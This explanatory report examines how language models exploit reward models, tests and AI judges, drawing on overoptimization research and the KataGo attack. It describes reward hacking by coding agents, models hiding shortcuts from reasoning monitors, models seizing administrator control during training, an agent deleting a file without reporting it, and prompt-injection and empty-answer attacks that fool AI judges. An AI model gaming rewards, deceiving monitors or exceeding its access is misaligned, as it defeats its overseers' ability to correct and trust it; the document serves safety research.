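A capable AI system can also be attacked by another model that its own developers are training. Developers of language models often train a reward model to score answers, then train the language model to get higher scores. If the reward model has blind spots like KataGo's, the language model can learn to exploit them by writing answers that score well without being good.

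### From human comparisons to scores

People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers take a language model, change it so that it outputs a single number for each answer, and train it to predict those choices. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

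1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

R(A) and R(B) are the scores of the two answers. This is the Elo formula in different units, with answers in place of players. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A leads by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by 3.5, the chance is 97%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made.

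People might compare tens of thousands of pairs. The finished reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody reads.

### How a model learns to raise its score

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developers keep the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the language model itself. After the reward model scores a set of answers, an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and this repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

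Developers usually subtract a penalty when the model strays from its starting point. For a prompt x and an answer y, the model in training receives

R(x, y) − λ × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would give that answer, π(y|x) is the current model's probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become 100 times as likely gets a penalty of 4.6λ, since the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6. The average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the answers the model now gives is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

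A small example, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows what the penalty does. A model has three possible answers to a prompt, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third only 2% of the time. The third contains a feature that the reward model wrongly rates highly, so suppose that the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The best policy under the penalty gives each answer with a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(score/λ):

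| Penalty strength λ | How often the model gives each answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78%, 13%, 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 14%, 0%, 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Training with the stronger penalty mostly shifts the model from the mediocre answer to the good one. With the weaker penalty, the model ends up giving mostly the worst answer. True quality drops below where it started while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

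### The parallel with the attack on KataGo

Each part of the Go attack has a counterpart here:

| Attack on KataGo | Training against a reward model |
|---|---|
| The adversary | The model in training |
| KataGo, the victim | The reward model |
| The result of a game | The score of an answer |
| Running KataGo's network on any position | Getting a score for every answer tried |
| Ring positions, rare in KataGo's training | Answers unlike those that people compared |

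KataGo judged ordinary positions very well, and the adversary won by steering the game into unusual ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, similarly notes that a reward model may be unreliable for the kinds of answers that training encourages, even if it predicts existing human choices well.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* explicitly connects this kind of training to KataGo. FAR AI argues that the relationship between the model in training and its overseer is adversarial from the start, because the model's reward comes from the overseer's output. The essay rates the risk of exploitation as high for this kind of training, but low to medium for models trained only to imitate human examples, because those models gain nothing by fooling a grader.

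Exploits of a reward model are harder to detect than exploits of KataGo. The rules of Go decide who won, so KataGo's mistakes showed up as losses however high it had estimated its chance of winning. When a language model is trained against a reward model, the reward model's estimate is itself the result. That score rises whether the answers are improving or the language model is exploiting the reward model, so developers have to check the answers some other way to tell which is happening.

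In other respects, the reward model is less vulnerable than KataGo. The cyclic adversary was far too weak at Go to beat KataGo without exploiting it, whereas a language model can raise its score by giving better responses, and usually does so at first.

Developers can also update the reward model during training, using new human comparisons of the latest answers, whereas the adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. FAR AI sees this as a major advantage, provided that people notice and correct an exploit faster than the model being trained learns to use it.

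The penalty has no equivalent in the Go attack either. The adversary started from random weights and could develop any style of play, however strange. A language model starts from sensible writing, and the penalty reduces its reward as it moves further from that starting point. FAR AI notes that reward models still give high scores to some gibberish even after repeated retraining, which is why developers need the penalty.

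A model can learn to exploit a reward model without any intent to deceive. Training reinforced the cyclic adversary's winning moves against KataGo, even though the adversary had no concept of what KataGo was. Reinforcement learning likewise strengthens whatever scored well, even if the model has no concept that a reward model exists. A model that has learned about its grader could also search for the grader's weaknesses on purpose.

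### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with this model and trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models while tracking the scores from both the smaller models and the large one.

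They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true reward R, set to zero at the start, followed one of two curves:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both, α describes how much true reward the model gains as it first moves away from its starting point, and β describes how quickly further movement reduces that gain. Their values depend on the reward model and the optimization method.

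Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a value of α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out as the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a value of β × e^(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

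Best-of-n sampling is easy to work through because its KL divergence follows from the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Later work showed that this is an upper bound rather than an exact value. Taking it as exact, and using illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, gives:

| d | KL divergence | Number of samples, n | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
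| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

A developer who picked the highest-scoring of 22,000 answers would do no better than one who picked the highest-scoring of six. With 24 million answers, the chosen one would on average be no better than one picked at random, despite having by far the highest score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fit. They found no equally good formula for the smaller reward model's scores.

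The fall in true quality after the peak resembles the Go attack. Random noise in the reward model's scores can't fully explain it. If the score were true quality plus noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, only half of any gain in score would be real, because picking high-scoring answers would partly mean picking lucky ones. But true quality would keep rising with the score, however strong the optimization. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, for which its scores stop tracking quality.

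### Larger reward models and more data

The reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they got larger, β fell smoothly and the peak true reward rose, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a steady gain in robustness. Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger model started out better and so gained less from the training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between score and true reward was nearly identical. This is reassuring about the effect of greater capability, but the evidence comes from two model sizes tested in 2022. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate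 a reward model.

They could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If developers have M comparisons and let the model move by a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

While K is smaller than log M, the gain grows with √K (d), which matches the straight start of the 2022 curves. Once K is well above log M, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support further gains. Developers should therefore allow more movement only as log M grows, so ten times as many comparisons justify adding only about 2.3 to K.

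Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak true reward. For the smallest reward models, a curve based on log M, without the square root, fit about as well. With either curve, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

### Exploited reward models since 2025

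*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a reward exploit in ChatGPT, which increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in its answers. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this signal scored answers that mentioned the creatures higher than other answers to the same problem.

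The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which made them nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. The habit also spread to responses without that personality, partly because OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as training examples. OpenAI removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and developed the habit too. The harm was trivial, but the exploit lasted through several releases of a very widely used product before OpenAI found the cause, and a less conspicuous habit might have lasted longer.

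*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a more damaging exploit. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the language model trained against it apologized so persistently that the training collapsed.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. (This Wang is not the first author of the KataGo paper.) They trained small language models from the Qwen and Llama families against reward models from both families, and used two larger reward models to measure true quality. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in score had no matching gain in true quality.

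The two reward models were equally accurate, predicting 79.8% of the comparisons set aside for testing, but they had different blind spots. Neither could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and the Llama one to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. The researchers then asked the trained models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, along with ordinary factual questions:

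| | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83% and 95% | 10% and 21% |
| Trained against the Qwen reward model | 97% and 100% | 10% and 10% |
| Trained against the Llama reward model | 17% and 30% | 67% and 98% |

In each cell, the first figure is for the Qwen language model and the second is for the Llama model. A developer comparing the two reward models by accuracy would have had no warning that training with one would lead a model to make things up and training with the other would lead it to avoid answering.

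True quality leveled off in these experiments, whereas it had fallen in the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for straying from the starting model, which Gao and colleagues had mostly switched off. When Gao and colleagues did use the penalty, it stopped the model earlier along the same curve but did not improve the curve. The findings are compatible because a model that stops near the peak does not reach the decline.

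Developers can't avoid the problem by training the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that do this.

### Rewards from tests and programs

For tasks such as programming, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check. The model being trained writes code, and the reward depends on whether that code passes a set of tests. Tests have no learned blind spots, but they check only some of what the developers want. If the tests for a sorting program use five lists, a program that stores the five correct answers will pass without being able to sort.

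Current models find such shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested coding agents on tasks where they could cheat by storing the expected answers or editing the test files. Hidden extra tests, an obvious remedy, added very little to detection beyond the study's other methods. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. Most would not admit it when asked.

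*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects further cases. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark, and judged that Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working it out in 63% of the successful attempts. The research group METR found that a model cheated in 80% of runs both with and without a request not to cheat. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, it cheated in 95%.

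Unlike the cyclic adversary, these models often reason explicitly about their exploits. Rogero quotes reasoning from OpenAI models during training that included plans to make a check always return "true". In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that measures success. When models cheated, their written reasoning contained an explicit justification 72% of the time.

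A successful cheat earns a high reward, so training makes the model more likely to repeat it. Rogero describes a severe example from 2026, in which OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this in early July after a crash, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon after they attacked outside companies, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

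It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for one company's models in each study, and a third in which more capable models cheated less.

### Countermeasures

Developers can make a reward harder to exploit, correct it during training, or check some answers by a more reliable method.

When Wang, Du and colleagues picked the best of 64 answers, more training data reduced the unsupported share of the gain in score, from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. It made much less difference whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family.

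*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed another remedy, which is to use several reward models so that an answer has to score well with all of them. Ensembles work best when their members make different mistakes, but reward models that share their early training often make the same ones. Go has the same problem, since KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would probably all judge a doomed ring of stones to be safe.

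Wang, Du and colleagues tried an ensemble of two reward models from different families, counting only the lower score. They compared it with a penalty on long answers and with several kinds of audit. In an audit, the more reliable measure of quality replaces the reward model's score for a small share of answers, and the model in training also pays a fine if the reward model had overrated the answer by too much. The outcome was how often two language models judged the trained model's answers better than the starting model's:

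| Countermeasure | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Random audits of 2% of answers, large fines | 67.2% |
| Random audits of 20% of answers, small fines | 71.4% |
| Audits of answers on which two reward models disagreed | 73.1% |
| Penalty on long answers | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two reward models | 61.4% |

The ensemble and the length penalty did worse than doing nothing. Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones, even though the expected fine was the same. The targeted audits worked best, but they checked 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%, because the two reward models disagreed more as training went on. The model may also have learned to stay just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit, but the evidence is slight and could be due to chance. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and each condition was run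 two or three times, so the ranking might change at a larger scale.

Retraining the reward model should help a great deal in theory. Gao and colleagues worked out what would happen if developers divided the training into k equal rounds with a new reward model for each, assuming that α and β stayed the same and that the distances added up. The true reward would be

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This is k times what a single round gives at distance d/k, so the best achievable true reward would be k times as high with k rounds as with one.

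Practice falls well short of that. Wolf and colleagues asked whether retraining only postpones exploitation, as when new adversarial policies keep appearing. They ran four rounds of training with a small language model, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The reward models became more robust, especially when each one trained on the comparisons from all the rounds so far. But improvement slowed after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every version they tried. These results are more encouraging than those from KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defense, but nobody in Wolf and colleagues' experiments was searching for the worst case.

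Developers could also train the reward model on deliberate attacks. Wang, Du and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Beigi and colleagues that uses an adversarially trained detector to audit rewards. In other systems, adversarial training worked well for the text classifiers that Howe and colleagues studied, which are built much like reward models, but KataGo kept losing to new adversaries despite it. A reward model in use is in a situation closer to KataGo's, because the language model keeps adapting to it throughout training.

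For rewards based on tests, simple repairs can prevent most cheating. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* experiments, making the test environment harder to tamper with cut the rate of cheating from about 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%. Models completed as many tasks as before. But some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks began to cheat on harder versions, where an honest solution was more difficult to find.

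Catching one agent's cheat may not stop its teammates from cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it went on to cheat.

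### How often current agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol's was 1.1%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other end of the range. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

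The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and two Gemini 4 models from Google differ by more than a factor of two, at 8.0% and 18.6%. Leading models would probably cheat at broadly similar rates if cheating were an unavoidable result of training capable models on imperfect rewards, so developers can evidently reduce it a great deal with existing methods. The tracker doesn't show which methods, or whether the models that cheat less had rewards that were harder to exploit or more training against cheating.

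The low rates are also averages over a fixed set of scenarios, and nobody searched for the situations in which each model cheats most. So GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% measures average-case performance, and the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* results suggest that harder tasks could raise it.

In training, even a rate that low can be enough to teach a model to cheat. The main training runs by Wang, Du and colleagues were small by industry standards, but each scored 307,200 answers. If 0.8% of the answers in such a run were cheats that the grader accepted, the training would reward cheating about 2,500 times.

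## Can AI judges and overseers be exploited?

Developers often use a general-purpose language model as an AI judge in place of a reward model. The judge reads a task and an answer, then writes a verdict. It might seem harder to fool because it was trained on a wide range of text and can follow detailed grading instructions. An AI judge is one kind of overseer, an AI system that grades, checks or supervises another, and many plans for keeping advanced AI safe rely on overseers.

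### A fixed text that outscored leading models

By 2024 several popular benchmarks used GPT-4 to grade other models. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always prints the same text. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compared this text with GPT-4's real answer to each of 805 questions.

The judge preferred texts that simply asked for a good grade, such as "Pick me!", less than 1% of the time. Zheng and colleagues succeeded with a text that imitated the format of the judge's input. The judge received the question and both answers in a single document. The null model's text told it to ignore the answers above, then presented a fake question that asked for no output, followed by two blank answers. GPT-4 tends to pick the first answer when two look the same, and the fake labels made that choice count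 as a vote for the null model. The text also worked when the benchmark swapped the order of the answers.

This handwritten text won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark's adjustment for length. The researchers then added a near-gibberish prefix and refined it by random search, keeping changes that made the judge more likely to choose the null model. They ran the search on public questions, without using any from the benchmarks.

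| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified real model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The attackers had gray-box access, as in the attack on KataGo. A more capable judge was not safer. With two Llama 3 models as judges, the handwritten text won only 2.9% and 0.4% of comparisons, perhaps because those models were worse at following instructions, including the attackers'. After a random search against those judges, the text won about 95% of comparisons with both.

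Two simple defenses also failed. The first kept the judge's real instructions secret and published only reworded versions, but an attack developed on the reworded versions still won 92.1% of comparisons under the real instructions. The second filtered out improbable text but let the handwritten version of the attack through.

The attack is a prompt injection, since the judge treated part of an answer as its instructions. KataGo made a different kind of mistake, because it had the exact board position and evaluated it wrongly.

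### Empty answers that judges accept

A later attack needed no fake instructions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered it when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The judge was given a question, the correct answer and the model's response, and had the seemingly easy task of checking whether the response matched the correct answer. The model in training had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

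The researchers then tried ten empty responses on a range of judges, using five sets of mathematical and general questions. The responses included a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in several languages. The table compares how often some of the judges accepted them with the same judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a test made up of ordinary responses:

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Empty responses accepted, average | Empty responses accepted, worst case |
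|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate as judges, but Qwen accepted empty responses more than four times as often, a difference that a developer comparing only their accuracy would have missed.

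In its worst case, Qwen accepted the word "Solution" as a correct answer to problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, 90.9% of the time. A model trained against this judge would get more reward by always writing "Solution" than by trying to solve the problems, unless it could solve more than nine in ten.

The judge may be solving the problem itself and, when its solution matches the correct answer, accepting the response without properly checking it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, traces one weakness in judges to this tendency and reports that it grows with model size. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed the question from the judge's instructions, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty responses fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where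 a judge often needs to see the question.

However, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest was the hardest to fool but was nearly useless as a judge. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judged well and made fairly few false acceptances, but the two largest were easier to fool again.

Extra computation did not reliably help either. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason in writing and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

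### A hardened judge

Zhao and colleagues also trained a judge to resist the attack. They cut each of 20,000 model-written solutions down to its first sentence, labeled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The judge, built on Qwen2.5-7B, accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. It scored 94.5% on VerifyBench, so it was not simply rejecting everything.

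This is a better result than KataGo's developers got from adding rings to its training. The new examples were English sentences and included none of the ten test responses, yet the judge also learned to reject punctuation and Japanese. But the test resembles replaying the original cyclic adversary against an updated KataGo, which also stopped losing to that adversary. A harder test is to train a new model against the hardened judge and see whether it finds other responses that the judge wrongly accepts. New phrases that fool ordinary judges are not hard to find. A search for phrases similar to "Thought process:" found "mental process", which GPT-4o accepted 16.1% of the time on school arithmetic.

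Judges that screen for harmful content have other weaknesses. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes an attack in which a model puts emojis inside the words of its answer. The emojis change how the judge's software splits the words into tokens, which makes the judge worse at recognizing harmful content.

### The argument about helpers

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* builds a general argument on weaknesses like these. FAR AI calls the system that developers want to deploy the main system, and any AI system that helps to train or check it a helper. The argument runs as follows:

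1. Most plans for making an advanced AI system safe use helpers to train or check it.
2. Helpers have exploitable flaws, as other machine learning systems do.
3. Training often rewards the main system for whatever gets a good verdict from the helper, which includes exploiting those flaws.
4. The main system will therefore learn to exploit its helpers, and the plans will fail.

The essay's main concern is how an exploited helper affects the system it trains. A judge that accepts the word "Solution" as an answer does no damage by itself, but it trains a model that doesn't solve problems. Similarly, a helper that could not tell honest behavior from a convincing imitation would train a system to imitate honesty.

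The first premise describes common practice. The second is well supported for the judges above and for neural networks generally, though nobody has proved that every helper must be exploitable. The last step is the weakest, because a flaw does harm only if training finds it and nobody corrects it in time.

### FAR AI's risk ratings

Plans differ in how much they expose their helpers, and the essay rates five kinds. The ratings are FAR AI's subjective judgments from 2023:

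| Plan | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

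The main system's ability to exploit the helper depends on its computing power and on how much it knows about the helper. Its incentive to do so depends mostly on whether the helper's verdict feeds back into training.

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work that they could not evaluate alone. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge. This is meant to expose tricks that would fool an unaided person. But a debater gains by persuading the judge even when it is wrong, so the essay rates the risk of exploitation as high as for an ordinary reward model. If an argument fools both the person and the AI helping them, the method offers no further protection.

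Imitative amplification starts with a model trained to imitate people. Developers let it split a hard question into parts and pass them to copies of itself. They then train a new model to imitate what the whole group produces, and repeat the process. The model has good information about its own weaknesses, so its ability to exploit them is rated high. It has little incentive to do so, since it gets better results by asking its copies questions they can handle. However, one misleading answer could spread through the rest of the group's work.

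Auditing tools include programs that search for bad behavior and methods that inspect a model's internal workings. If developers use them only after training, the main system can't practice against them and may not know what they test. The incentive is still not zero, because a company is unlikely to throw away an expensive model after one failed check. It will probably adjust the training and try again. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of slipping past an audit. If developers retrain it up to 20 times, and each attempt leaves it unsafe with a fresh 5% chance, the probability that it eventually passes is

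1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

No system in this example tries to fool the audit. The developers' own retries select a model that passes.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected to the argument in an online discussion of the essay. Greenblatt argued that ordinary training on human feedback doesn't need a robust reward model if developers keep collecting human judgments during training.

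If the main system finds a flaw in the reward model, it begins to give answers that exploit the flaw. Human graders see some of those answers and mark them down, and the next version of the reward model learns from the correction. It will still have other flaws, but they don't matter much, because it only has to judge the main system's current answers until the next batch of human judgments arrives. Training with a fragile reward model therefore requires more human data. Greenblatt believed that larger models were already getting better at learning from small amounts of feedback, and expected this to continue. The process still requires human graders who are hard to fool.

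Greenblatt also doubted that an exploited reward model was dangerous. It would usually make the product worse, and because the problem can arise without a very clever model, companies would run into it early and have strong commercial reasons to fix it.

### Gleave's answer

Adam Gleave of FAR AI accepted much of this. Developers deploy the main system, not the reward model, so flaws left in the reward model are harmless if its feedback has taught the main system to behave well. Gleave thought a somewhat improved version of ordinary human feedback might well be enough for things to go acceptably, though he wanted a larger margin of safety.

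The disagreement was partly about how much extra human data a fragile reward model would need. Gleave pointed out that the number of corrections might grow in proportion to the task's difficulty or exponentially. In the earlier example of ring fights in Go, ten features can each vary in three ways. A learner that understands each feature separately might need only 30 examples, while one that treats every combination as new would need 59,049. KataGo's record with rings is closer to the second case, while the hardened judge, which learned from examples of English sentences to reject a colon, is closer to the first.

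Gleave's main reservation was about tasks where developers want a model to go well beyond human ability. A model that has learned from human writing already has many human skills, and a little feedback can bring them out. Teaching it something no human can do would take far more training. People could not supply new judgments fast enough, so developers would rely on the reward model for longer and the main system would exploit it. Human graders may also be less reliable on such tasks. In one case described in the essay, people rewarded a simulated robot for grasping an object when it had only appeared to do so.

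Gleave also feared that rewarding bad behavior, even briefly, could have lasting effects. Later training might remove the behavior, or it might teach the model to hide it. Later experiments give this concern some support. Researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments from real production training. Once it was cheating successfully in more than 2% of attempts, it also behaved worse on every test they ran for other kinds of misconduct. These results count against the view that an exploited reward only makes a worse product, although the documents had made the cheats easier to find.

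Greenblatt suggested training directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gleave guessed that this would move the problem rather than solve it. Researchers later measured overoptimization with such methods, which supports that guess.

### Evidence that would favor each side

Developers could test Greenblatt's view by counting how many human judgments it takes to keep exploits below a fixed level, such as 1% of answers, in successive generations of models. If the number stays level or falls as models improve, fragile reward models are manageable. If it rises faster than developers can collect judgments, Gleave's concern becomes a practical problem even for ordinary tasks.

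Researchers could test the harder case by having people grade tasks whose answers only the researchers know. The graders would judge work they can't fully check, and the researchers would compare the grades with the correct answers over many rounds of training. If Greenblatt is right, corrections will keep the grades and the true results rising together. If the grades rise while the true results get worse, and new human judgments don't close the gap, then the graders' own errors are contributing to it.

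The evidence so far is mixed. Retraining helped in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, though with diminishing returns. Those experiments used a larger reward model in place of human graders, so they left out human fatigue and limited budgets. OpenAI removed the reward behind ChatGPT's goblin habit, as Greenblatt would expect, but the correction was much slower than his argument assumes, even though anyone could see the habit.

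### The training accident at Google

An auditing tool can become a training signal by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run was small and not part of any production model.

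The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run after Google had stopped showing the grader the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

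If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run there were 126 by the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for talk of cheating would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

As with KataGo, training against a fixed evaluator improved the score without producing what the evaluator was supposed to measure. But KataGo misjudged positions even though its input included the whole board, whereas a grader that reads the model's reasoning may judge every word correctly and still miss a shortcut that the model leaves out. A more accurate grader would not solve that problem. Nobody was looking for an exploit, and the model only had to leave the shortcut out of its reasoning, rather than find a strange strategy like the cyclic attack.

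The accident is also easier to fix than KataGo's blind spot, because developers can stop rewarding or penalizing the reasoning. Google cites the run as a reason for its policy of not penalizing models' reasoning. In FAR AI's terms, reading a model's reasoning is a fairly low-risk audit as long as the audit isn't used in training, but the misplaced penalty gave the model the same incentive as a reward model does.

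Avoiding training on a model's reasoning may not always be enough to keep shortcuts visible in it. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any other current model on a test of how well models can control the content of their reasoning. A model with that ability could leave out a shortcut if it had some other reason to hide it.

### Designs that tolerate exploits

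FAR AI is more hopeful about designing training to limit the damage from an exploited helper than about making every helper robust. It compares this to computer security, where engineers fix flaws in programs but also limit what each program may do, so that an attacker can do less with any flaw the engineers missed.

Developers can limit how hard the main system optimizes against the helper that judges its answers. The penalty for straying from the starting model does this, and best-of-n sampling has a stricter built-in limit. If the starting model would produce a certain exploit once in a million answers, picking the best of 100 will select it for at most about one prompt in 10,000, however highly the judge rates it. Picking the best of a million would raise that limit to about 63% of prompts. The same limit applies to good answers that the starting model rarely produces.

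Sampling many answers for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so the essay suggests training a model to imitate the selected answers. Developers would have to watch the number of rounds, because in the worst case, three rounds of imitating the best of 100 answers could raise the same exploit's frequency from one in a million answers to 63%.

Another approach is to keep some checks out of training. The essay recommends running them in isolation, so the main system can't query them, and using several that work in different ways, such as a search for bad behavior and an inspection of the model's internals. If three checks each miss 10% of unsafe models and their mistakes are independent, only one unsafe model in 1,000 passes all three, compared with one in ten if the checks share the same blind spot. Adjusting a model after a failed check also weakens the protection each time, as the repeated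 audit example showed.

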